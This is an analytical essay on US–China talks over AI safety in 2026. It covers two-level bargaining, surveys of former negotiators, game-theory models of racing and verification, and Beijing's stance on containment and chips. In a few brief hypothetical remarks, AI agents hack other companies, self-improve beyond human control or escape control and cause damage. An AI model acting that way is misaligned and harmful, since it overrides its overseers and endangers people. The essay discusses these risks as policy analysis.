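Finance officials may also prefer different remedies from arms control specialists. In September Bessent said that developers should be liable for what their agents do, including when an agent hacks another company. Liability makes a company pay for harm without requiring an official to decide how it should build a model. An arms control specialist would be more likely to ask what the two sides should count and who may inspect it. The talks with China went to the Treasury, although the State Department had placed its new Bureau of Emerging Threats in its arms control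 wing. Some experts took that placement as a sign that Washington now gave cyber and AI capabilities the same strategic weight as nuclear weapons, according to Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026).

### Bargaining abroad and at home

In his 1988 essay *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam compared international negotiation to a game played at two tables. The negotiator faces a foreign counterpart at one table and, at the other, the people at home whose consent is needed, such as legislators, agencies and industries. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win this consent the negotiator's "win-set". Two governments can reach an agreement only if it lies in both win-sets.

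Suppose an American and a Chinese diplomat are negotiating a deadline for their countries to report serious AI incidents to each other. Congress would consider any deadline longer than ten days worthless, and the Chinese agencies want at least five days to investigate before they report anything. The diplomats could then agree on a deadline of five to ten days. If the Chinese agencies insisted on at least 14 days, the diplomats could not reach an agreement, however well they got on.

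A negotiator can gain from having a small win-set. If the American official can show that Congress will accept six days at most, the Chinese side has to settle for five or six. But if Congress insists on four, the talks fail. Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break a promise it could have kept, from involuntary defection, in which the negotiator meant to keep the promise but could not get it carried out at home.

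Involuntary defection is a particular danger for an AI diplomat, because private companies own the models and employ most of the people who understand them. During the Cold War, governments owned the missiles they negotiated over. R. David Edelman, a former American official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out on the Brookings podcast that no state has a monopoly on AI. An American negotiator has to ask the companies which promises are technically possible, may be unable to check their answers, and then needs the same companies to carry out any agreement. Bessent said in May that everything the leading developers had done with the government so far had been voluntary. In September he said that the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to", but he cannot offer a slowdown to He if that decision belongs to the companies.

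Companies also make decisions that affect foreign relations. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor.

Congress further narrows the range of agreements that could win approval in the United States. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he would be "very wary" of an AI channel with China because it would probably involve theft of intellectual property. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. He Lifeng also has to negotiate with officials at home, although outsiders can see less of that process. Those officials presumably include Ding, who outranks him in the party and coordinates the policy that any promise about AI would affect.

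Support at home can also make an agreement easier. Putnam's main example was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. He argued that a faction inside each government already wanted the policy and used the foreign demand to get it through. The American technology leaders who called for slower AI development in 2026 could help American negotiators in the same way. But Trump told Fox News in May that it was hard to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", though he also said he wanted some. On the pace of development, the president's view may limit the negotiators more than the companies do. The companies' view is uncertain too, since calling for a slowdown in general is easier than accepting a particular rule.

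Beijing can follow this argument in the newspapers. In an NPR interview carried by WVIA, Center said Beijing might see it as an opportunity for Chinese companies to keep selling their models around the world while the United States wrestles with the dilemmas of AI.

Kimmel proposes that negotiators ask for public comments before the talks, as Washington did for its new Board of Trade with China. Companies and scientists could say which safety measures would work less well without the other country's participation, and which practices industry already supports. Officials would learn more about what they could deliver, though a company might still withhold information that would embarrass it or help a rival.

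### What experienced negotiators think is feasible

Kimmel also polled 13 people. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six took part in unofficial talks or worked on AI safety. Kimmel gave them twelve possible topics for an official dialogue, some drawn from *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Each person gave every topic two ratings from 1 to 5, one for the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress and one for the topic's importance in reducing serious risks.

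Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials expected much less of it. They rated only two topics as more than 50% feasible. One was nuclear risk, which the governments had already reached agreement on once. The other was using new AI models to find and repair weaknesses in open-source software, the freely shared code that much of the internet runs on. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent.

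When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

- the risk that current or coming models will help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

Kimmel found the respondents through professional connections and referrals, and the groups are tiny. If one of the seven officials had changed a rating from 1 to 5, the group's average would have risen by more than half a point. The poll also doesn't show which group is right. The former officials have seen many talks fail, but few of those were about AI. People who give their time to unofficial talks on AI safety presumably believed in them beforehand. Still, it is notable that neither of the two topics the officials thought feasible would require a developer to slow down. Biosecurity controls would require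 more of developers, and the officials thought the chance of progress on them was no better than even.

Center's advice to the new negotiators is close to the officials' view. He told them to manage expectations, because he doubts that China will put concern about AI risks ahead of its geopolitical ambitions. He also told them to have a formula ready to "test, press and verify" China on anything it agreed to, and to remember that the United States "must lead in all facets of AI".

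These pieces of advice are in tension. If the United States has to lead in everything, its negotiators can't offer a limit that might make it fall behind, so their win-set shrinks before talks begin. Checking on China would be hard to arrange unless China could also check on the United States, which would mean opening American companies to some form of inspection. Center's answer is to look for specific national security risks on which the two countries' interests coincide, since he thinks a "mega treaty" to slow AI down is unlikely.

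### What unofficial talks supply

In unofficial talks, outsiders do work that officials don't have time for. Edelman has spent seven years in a dialogue on AI and national security run by Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. He said people in government cannot sit through a hundred hours of discussion or write a 50-page study of every question, so they rely on outsiders to do it. The outsiders can also explore an idea while both governments keep what Edelman called "total deniability".

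Such dialogues have multiplied. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counts 12 between China and Western countries, according to Kimmel. Some cover more than safety. In October 2025, former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry met in Beijing for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy. They discussed chips, AI and mobile networks off the record and drew up recommendations for both governments, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

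Participants also learn how the other side's thinking is changing. Edelman was struck to hear from Beijing that the technology was moving too fast for even the Chinese government to keep up with. Hass, who has worked on the same dialogue, said some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and others suddenly moved things forward. That is a reason not to judge an official dialogue by one bad session, although participants could use the same argument to defend any long and unproductive series of meetings.

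It is hard to show that these unofficial talks have changed policy. In July 2026 Edelman said both countries were concerned about non-state actors using AI for biological or cyber attacks. In September Bessent included non-state actors in his list of dangers. The talks may have contributed to this, but Bessent had already raised the subject in May, and any official who had read about Mythos could have thought of it independently.

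Their other advantage is that they can include people from companies. Edelman noted that "intergovernmental" generally means that companies are not invited, while the dialogue on the digital economy included people from industry. In such a dialogue, someone who knows how a developer tests its models can explain this to a Chinese counterpart who does similar work. But these people can't make commitments for a government, and they can't make them for a company unless their employer has authorised it.

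## The case that safety talks will not end competitive pressure

Better preparation might have made the day of talks in Geneva more useful, but sceptics doubt that it would have changed much, because both governments would still have had good reasons to hurry their developers. Most of them favour some kind of dialogue but don't expect it to slow either country down.

### The argument from Washington

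Seth Center, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, wrote an essay for the New York Times in September 2026, shortly before Xi came to Washington. According to the NPR interviewer's summary in a conversation carried by WVIA, Center argued that if China behaves as it has in the past, it will have little interest in anything beyond a competitive advantage.

Center remarks that Beijing might see an opportunity in the American debate. Chinese officials know that many Americans are turning against new data centres, and they now hear the heads of the best American companies say that their own systems may be unsafe. Officials who took AI risk seriously would treat this as a warning about Chinese models too, since Center puts those only a few months behind. But Center expects the view of officials who think mainly about strategic competition to prevail, and they would see a rival about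 to hesitate.

This argument assumes only that Chinese officials would rather see the United States slow down alone than have both countries slow down together, not that they are reckless.

David Sacks puts more weight on trust. A venture capitalist who has invested in SpaceX and other companies, he was Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until May 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. In September he said that China had "already rejected" slowing down, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He contrasted AI with the Cold War nuclear rivalry, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify." If Americans paused all development, he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, the Chinese "will race ahead". Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could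 lose AI race to China* reported that in June he had put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

Sacks had sounded more hopeful in May. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, he called limited talks worthwhile, thought an agreement on cyber standards possible and cited the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons as a success. He probably hadn't changed his mind much by September. In May he was discussing how to keep dangerous tools away from "rogue actors", which would require little sacrifice from the United States, but the September proposal was to slow down, and the country could lose its lead by doing so.

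Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, has made this case most fully. Before the Beijing summit in May, he argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about a terrorist with a dangerous model, and that it therefore treats safety dialogues as a way to obtain technology it needs to catch up. He put the gap at eight months, which China believes it can close. That gives China a strong reason to refuse any limit that would keep the gap from closing.

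McGuire, who previously worked on arms control with Russia, also thinks Beijing would regard a limit on its AI as a form of arms control. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have said that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He adds that Chinese leaders have never been through anything like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Earlier negotiations between Washington and Moscow had produced nothing, he says, but the year after the crisis they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

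He predicted that nuclear weapons would probably be "a class of one", because there is no other military capability in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. The Shenzhen understanding of November goes a little further, since by Bessent's account it covers all major military operations. But it reserves only the decision to start an operation for humans, so both armed forces can keep using AI for nearly everything else. It also places no obligations on developers. McGuire thought the Washington summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support, and on military AI that view has held up so far. VOA reported that he still saw some value in dialogue as a way to understand the risks and build confidence.

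Trump has described AI as a contest with a single winner, writing on social media in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in ANI's *If they can't do it, step aside*). In a winner-takes-all contest, the first country to build sufficiently powerful AI would gain an economic and military lead that nobody could overcome, so finishing three months behind would be almost as bad as finishing three years behind. In May, alarm over Mythos had made an administration "once eager to gun for technological supremacy" reckon with what unchecked AI could do, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), but the September post suggests that Trump still put winning first.

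The Center's description of Beijing therefore also fits Washington fairly well. Appeals from industry and both parties for a meaningful AI framework "fell on deaf ears" at the September summit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A grand display for Xi reveals the limits of Trump's summitry* (2026). Rush Doshi, a China specialist, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* (2026) that the AI dialogue was thinner than expected, although expectations had been low. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University concluded in War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?* that neither side wants to slow development and that binding mutual rules are "currently off the table".

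### Why two sensible governments might both race

A small example from game theory shows how both governments could end up racing even if each would prefer that neither did. Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and restraint, meaning holding their developers to a slower, more careful pace. The invented scores below reflect everything a government cares about, including security and wealth, and higher is better. Each cell lists the American score first.

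| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3 points by holding back too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is one point better in both cases, so the United States doesn't need to guess what China will do. Game theorists say that racing "dominates" holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so it races too, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 1 when each could have had 3.

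Talks before the two governments choose would not change the numbers in this game, even if both sides' delegates were honest and well prepared and promised restraint. A government that believes the other's promise can get 4 instead of 3 by breaking its own, and a government that doubts the promise can get 1 instead of 0 by racing. Even complete trust would not produce restraint in this game, because a government does best by racing when it can rely on the other to hold back, although Sacks treats the lack of trust as the obstacle.

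### When racing endangers both countries

The table leaves out the reason for having safety talks at all, which is that a hurried developer might cause a disaster that harms both countries. Let L be the expected loss from such a disaster, meaning its probability multiplied by the damage. A 10% chance of losing 20 points, for example, gives an L of 2. Suppose that both countries bear this loss whenever at least one of them races, since an engineered virus or an uncontrolled AI agent would not stop at a border. A lone racer then gets 4 − L, its restrained rival gets −L, and two racers get 1 − L each. With L at 2, the table becomes:

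| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

A government that expects the other side to show restraint now does better by doing the same, because it gets 3 instead of 2. This holds whenever L is greater than 1. But a government that expects the other side to race bears the risk of disaster either way, so it still does better by racing, which gives it −1 instead of −2. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will.

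The larger L is, the less sure Washington has to be that China will restrain. Let q be the probability that Washington assigns to Chinese restraint. If Washington restrains instead of racing, it gains L − 1 if China also restrains and loses 1 if China races. Restraint is the better choice when q(L − 1) > 1 − q, which simplifies to q > 1/L. If L is 2, Washington has to think Chinese restraint more likely than not. If L is 4, it has to be more than 25% sure, and if L is 1.25, more than 80% sure.

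Talks can help in this second game. Officials can explain what they are doing to hold their developers back, which raises q, and they can share evidence of danger, which may raise the other side's estimate of L. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes a related argument for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not need trust. The example partly supports this. Neither government has to believe the other has good intentions, but each needs some reason to believe the other will hold back, and working brakes would provide one.

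But both governments have to see the danger. Suppose Washington puts L at 2 and Beijing puts it at 0.5. Beijing expects 3.5 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, so it races whatever Washington does. Washington can work this out, so it races too. It ends up with −1 by its own estimate, even though it feared a disaster and would have held back if Beijing had shared that fear.

### What a chance of getting caught would do

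Detection could make restraint hold even if neither side feared a disaster. Suppose that in the original game both governments have promised restraint, each has a probability p of catching the other if it cheats, and both race once that happens. A cheater gets 4 if it escapes notice and 1 if it is caught, for an average of 4 − 3p. Keeping the promise is worth 3, so restraint holds only if p is at least 1/3. Cheating is worth 3.25 if the chance of detection is one in four, so the agreement fails, but only 2.5 if the chance is one in two.

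In the example, inspectors need only a one-in-three chance of catching a violation, so they could miss half of all violations and still be good enough. That is a much lower standard than Sacks and McGuire suggest when they call verification impossible.

But this calculation holds only if inspectors catch the cheater before it has gained anything. A developer that had worked in secret for four months would keep what it had learned after being caught. If its head start were worth one point, a cheating country would get 2 after exposure instead of 1, and p would have to be at least 1/2. If the head start were worth two points, only certain detection would be enough. With the two countries perhaps eight months apart, a few months of secret work could matter a great deal. Neither man's remarks settle the technical question of whether any method of verification could work that quickly.

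Restraint is also harder to sustain when a government believes that the winner takes all. Suppose it expects 10 from racing alone instead of 4. The chance of detection would then have to be at least seven in nine, or about 78%. Without detection, L would have to be greater than 7 for restraint to be the best reply to restraint. A government that believes in a decisive victory can therefore be quite worried about disaster and still race.

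### Companies race each other too

The example so far has treated each country as a single decision-maker, but several companies in each country compete to build the best models. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes competitive pressure on both companies and governments in the Indian Express article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*. Frontier models are expensive to build, so companies compete for users and high valuations, and some are preparing to sell shares to the public. Governments hold back from restraining these companies because they fear rival governments.

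The fiercest pressure on American technology leaders since the release of ChatGPT has come from one another, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), though they often cite China as the reason they can't stop. If the article is right, even a complete halt in China would leave an American developer with most of its reasons to hurry.

If the first table described two American companies instead of the two countries, an agreement between Bessent and He would not change any of its numbers. A company that slowed down to honor the agreement would get 0 if its rival carried on.

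A law could change these payoffs. Suppose the United States imposed a 2-point fine on any developer that raced. A developer that raced would then get 2 points against a restrained rival and −1 against a racing one, while a developer that showed restraint would still get 3 and 0. Restraint would be better in both cases, as it would be with any fine above 1 point. No authority could fine the United States and China in this way, but each government can fine its own companies. In principle, then, the race within each country is much easier to stop than the race between the two countries.

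Competition between the two countries makes it harder to stop the race among their companies. Washington is reluctant to restrain its companies while it expects Chinese companies to continue, and Beijing has the same reason not to restrain its own. According to the Associated Press, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote before the September summit that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies.

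Sacks thinks companies could solve the problem themselves. In a post on X quoted by ANI, he said he would support any developer that slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening, and told developers to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also told those who can't make their products safe to step aside for people who can. A company that took this advice would get the 0 in the table while its rivals continued. Several companies could try to slow down together, but competition law may forbid such an agreement, and Sacks opposes suspending that law so that developers can "form a cartel".

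Companies have also influenced how Washington sees the contest with China. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had argued against safety regulation by citing the danger of Chinese dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* presents both as part of a story that benefits the companies.

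An argument can be correct even if it benefits the people who make it. But if American officials relied on companies that wanted light regulation to tell them how much there was to win, they may have overestimated the value of winning alone.

### What Beijing would have to believe

Safety talks will not end competitive pressure if Beijing thinks the expected loss from a disaster is small, or if it thinks the loss is large but expects the United States to race anyway. Center's remarks don't distinguish between these two possibilities, which call for different responses.

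Some evidence suggests that Beijing thinks the loss is small. Bresnick believes Beijing is optimistic about managing the near-term risks. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, explains that American developers are concentrating on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and think it may soon accelerate beyond human control. Chinese developers work on it too, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they consider that point a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and Chan asks why they would accept a slowdown if they don't expect a crisis soon.

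Chan's account supports Center's forecast but gives a different reason. In Center's account, Chinese ambition outweighs the risk, whereas Chan describes officials who think the worst risks are remote. The difference matters for the talks because evidence about a dangerous model might change officials' estimate of the risk more easily than their ambition.

Chan's account also gives a reason to doubt the first table. Like Sullivan, he describes Chinese policymakers as focused on spreading AI through the economy. If so, they may care less than Americans do about being first to build the most powerful system. If Beijing valued winning alone at 2.5 instead of 4, it would prefer mutual restraint even without fearing disaster. But it would still race if it expected the United States to race, and Chan reports that Chinese companies are trying to go faster to narrow the gap.

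Some of what Center told NPR weakens his own premise. His essay argues from the past, but the changes he sees since 2024 include greater concern among Chinese researchers and more open talk about safety from Chinese leaders. Both suggest that Beijing's estimate of L may be rising. The change among researchers has some independent support. The Korea Times reported that Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, found that monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thinks that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor issue.

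Papers and speeches require little commitment, however. Better evidence would be Beijing accepting a limit that slowed a Chinese developer in return for an American limit. Beijing has not done this, but Washington has not offered such a trade. Trump rejected the idea at the United Nations two days before the summit. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the two countries to pace AI development jointly, though he expected this to be very difficult. He also wanted to keep the chip restrictions and slow China's progress, so a Chinese official could doubt that he was proposing equal restraint.

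We can't tell from the race which game the two countries are in, because racing is the best reply to racing in both tables. Two governments would behave as the United States and China do now if they cared only about winning, or if they feared a disaster and were willing to hold back together but didn't trust each other. The sceptics may well be right about what the current talks will achieve, but the race doesn't prove they are right about the countries' motives.

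The second table also rests on the assumption that one racer is as dangerous as two. The expected loss might instead be 2 with one country racing and 4 with both, because each would take more risks to beat the other. A country whose rival was racing would then get −3 by joining and −2 by staying out. Restraint would be the better choice whatever the other country did. A government that believed this would slow down without talks, but neither has done so.

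### Changing what there is to win

If talks can't remove the reasons to race, sharing the best model might. A commentary published by LawAI, a research organisation that studies AI and law, notes that a model is computer code, which can be copied at almost no cost. Whichever country built the best model could therefore give it to the other, and neither would gain a decisive advantage by finishing first. Suppose, in the first table, that a country racing alone had to share its model and both countries got 2. Each country would then do better by holding back, whether its rival also held back (3 instead of 2) or raced (2 instead of 1).

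The commentary itself calls a simple promise to share models "naive". Each country would have to check that the other had handed over its best model, which is no easier than checking that it had slowed development. China would also need enough chips to run the models it received. Sharing would spread any dangerous model to a second country.

McGuire would instead widen the gap. He considers three ways to change Beijing's attitude. He rejects loosening the chip controls because that relies on China's goodwill, and he rejects waiting for an AI version of the Cuban missile crisis because that risks disaster. He recommends "maximum pressure" by closing the loopholes that still let Chinese firms buy, rent or smuggle American chips. By his estimate, China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight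 months to 18 or 24. He argues that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep an agreement for fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect cheating.

In the terms of the example, McGuire wants to reduce what China can win by racing and increase what it gains from American restraint. But with a two-year lead, the United States would also have less to gain from mutual restraint, and less reason to offer even the modest limits on its own models that he has in mind.

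Nuclear history counts against McGuire's view that Beijing will negotiate seriously only once it has lost hope of catching up. Beijing denounced the test ban treaty that Washington and Moscow signed in 1963, when the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. China exploded its first bomb the next year. The Soviet Union accepted limits on its long-range missiles in 1972, after it had roughly caught up. Both cases fit better with Center's remark that China's own capable models, and the confidence they bring, might lead it to approach the talks differently this time.

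## How Beijing and Chinese experts see safety talks

The American sceptics base their forecasts partly on what they think Beijing wants. Chinese leaders have stated their aims in speeches and official summaries, and Chinese scholars have been more specific.

### The official position

Xi gave the fullest version on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). In the same passage, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above others'.

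Xi did not name the United States, but Beijing regularly accuses Washington of using national security as an excuse to restrict ordinary trade. For example, a Chinese company that wants advanced chips for a shopping app faces the same export controls as one that works for the army. Xi made the complaint in the safety section of his speech, so a Chinese negotiator who brings up chips at a meeting on AI risk, as the delegation in Geneva did, can claim to be following the president's outline.

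Xi also announced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed. Governments had just signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and regional centres for applying AI. Asia Times (2026) counted AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, most of them developing ones. Little of this concerns the dangers of frontier models. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to spread Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier organisations of this kind have had little success, and she won't be convinced by this one until a broader range of countries joins.

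Beijing prefers the United Nations for similar reasons. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) describes a government that wants an equal seat where countries set the standards. In talks with Washington, China faces a stronger party that controls part of its chip supply. At the UN, it can seek support from the many countries that have no frontier developers and may worry more about getting access to AI than about how fast it advances. But the UN has 193 members and negotiates slowly, so Beijing can discuss risks with Washington while leaving the rules to a forum that is unlikely to produce them soon.

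At the White House in September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He suggested they exchange views on risks and benefits and jointly prevent misuse. The summary mentions no limit on developers.

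China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had sounded a little more cautious in May, when he said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in its newsletter aisafetychina, Concordia AI took this as a sign that China would discuss a wide range of safety issues. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

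### Safety as a means of containment

Many Chinese commentators suspect that Washington's interest in safety is part of an effort to stop China from becoming stronger. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said so bluntly in a 30 August 2026 post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The account often signals official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

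Yuyuan Tantian (2026) argued that the US government had repeatedly failed to guard safety boundaries at home, yet wanted to make its own boundaries the global default. The account said the "control" that Washington proposed would make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies". It said that all parties had to jointly draw a clear line between real security threats and mere technological competition. It also cited a warning from China's industry ministry that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, could send users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent.

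The account demanded that, before any "substantive" talks, Washington prove American companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. He Lifeng still met Bessent three weeks later. Either the post overstated Beijing's terms, or Beijing does not yet consider the talks substantive.

On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published a paper on two possible futures for AI in 2028. In one, the United States leads by 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of the rules. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticized the paper, which it said advised Washington to take tougher measures to slow Chinese AI.

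Three weeks later Anthropic called on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause, because AI might soon be able to improve itself. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion days before the call. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that Global Times called Amodei's September essay on joint pacing a "Cold War playbook".

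The essay also called for continued chip controls, so a Chinese official could object to it without doubting Amodei's sincerity.

The US government has given Beijing more grounds for suspicion than any company has. In January 2026 it required Nvidia's H200 chips to pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, and required a share of the revenue for itself. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), this increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) described.

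On 8 September, twelve days before the New York talks, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In November, Trump suggested the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

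Bessent has also said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then offer them to the world. This is fairly close to what Yuyuan Tantian accuses Washington of doing.

The suspicion is well founded about chips, since Sullivan and McGuire both say openly that they want the controls to protect the American lead. It explains the dialogue as a whole less well, because the subject Bessent raises most often is keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. Doing that would require China to give up little and would do little for the American lead.

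Some versions of the containment theory also can't be disproved, because they would count any US decision about the pace of AI as containment. For example, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) that Chinese experts saw containment behind both American camps, those who want to slow AI down and those who refuse to stop.

Trump has the same suspicion in reverse. "They want to stop our progress", he said of the Chinese after the September summit.

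### Limits while behind, and the nuclear comparison

Even a limit that applies equally to both countries can hurt the one that is behind. Suppose the best American model scores 100, the best Chinese model scores 70, and both countries normally gain 5 points a month. China is six months behind. If both halve their pace, the gap stays at 30 points, but China now needs twelve months to cover it. If they instead agree to cap scores at 110, the United States reaches the cap in two months and China catches up in eight.

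The example shows why the form of a limit matters so much to Beijing, although no such scale exists and real developers don't improve so evenly. Calls for a slower pace resemble the first rule. China would have reason to prefer the second, which Washington would have reason to refuse.

China has long taken a similar view of nuclear arms control. It denounced the 1963 test ban before it had a bomb, and signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, two months after the last of its 45 tests. When the first Trump administration asked it to join American and Russian talks on limiting arsenals, Beijing refused because it had far fewer weapons. A senior Chinese official said in 2020 that China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level.

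In November 2026 Xi, Trump and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, promised a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting* (2026). Their declaration did not mention limits on their own arsenals.

The comparison fits China's conduct on AI, because Beijing accepts principles and discussions of risk but avoids numerical limits. It may also apply to inspections. A country with few missiles relies on hiding them, since an enemy that knew where they were could destroy them all. Chinese developers that rent or smuggle American chips would similarly have a lot to lose if inspectors could see where their computing power came from.

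China could stay far behind the United States in nuclear warheads for decades without being defenceless, because a few hundred can deter an attack. Staying behind in AI is harder to tolerate, because a company with last year's model loses customers. But China is only months behind in models, so it might reach rough equality much sooner than it could with warheads, which would put it in a stronger position to negotiate limits.

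Washington also controls chips that China wants. It could offer them in exchange for a limit on AI, though it has so far refused to, whereas it had little to offer Beijing in exchange for a smaller nuclear arsenal. A Chinese model that escaped control could also do damage in China whatever the Americans did, so Beijing has a reason to restrain its own developers even without an agreement. It already regulates them for its own purposes.

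Nobody has yet tested this reluctance in an official negotiation. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the new dialogue and incident channel would not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power, and that they include no enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. Beijing could accept all of these measures and still refuse any limit on AI.

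### What Chinese experts recommend

Chinese experts mostly favour talks, but they disagree about what has to come first. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two countries can work together without trusting each other. She faults Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat, and Beijing for asking for technical talks without publishing an agenda. As a result, the Americans shape much of what the two sides discuss.

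Xiao would begin with misuse by criminals and terrorists, and would have each government voluntarily list the AI-enabled cyber operations it considers unacceptable. She also wants regular technical meetings on how to test models before release. She thinks the obstacles are more political than technical, because specialists already discuss many of these subjects unofficially. To make progress easier, she asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session.

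Washington did not follow this advice in September, when it accused the six firms, or in November, when it restricted remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen summit. Both meetings took place anyway, but the second session of the AI dialogue apparently did not, and it is unclear whether the chip rule contributed.

Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also supports talks despite the rivalry. He said in September at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI because they increasingly need to cooperate. He left open how they should balance cooperation with competition.

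In their analysis of the May summit, three research assistants at Fudan University in Shanghai call chips the most consequential and most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. They think China is willing to discuss safety but won't accept case-by-case American licences as a substitute for fair market access. They note that Chinese-made chips accounted for more than 41% of the domestic AI accelerator market in 2025, which makes it easier for Beijing to turn down American terms.

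If Beijing applied the Fudan test strictly, every new chip rule would count against the dialogue. Xiao would rather protect the dialogue from such disputes, though her request for a pause in sanctions shows she doesn't think the two can be kept entirely separate.

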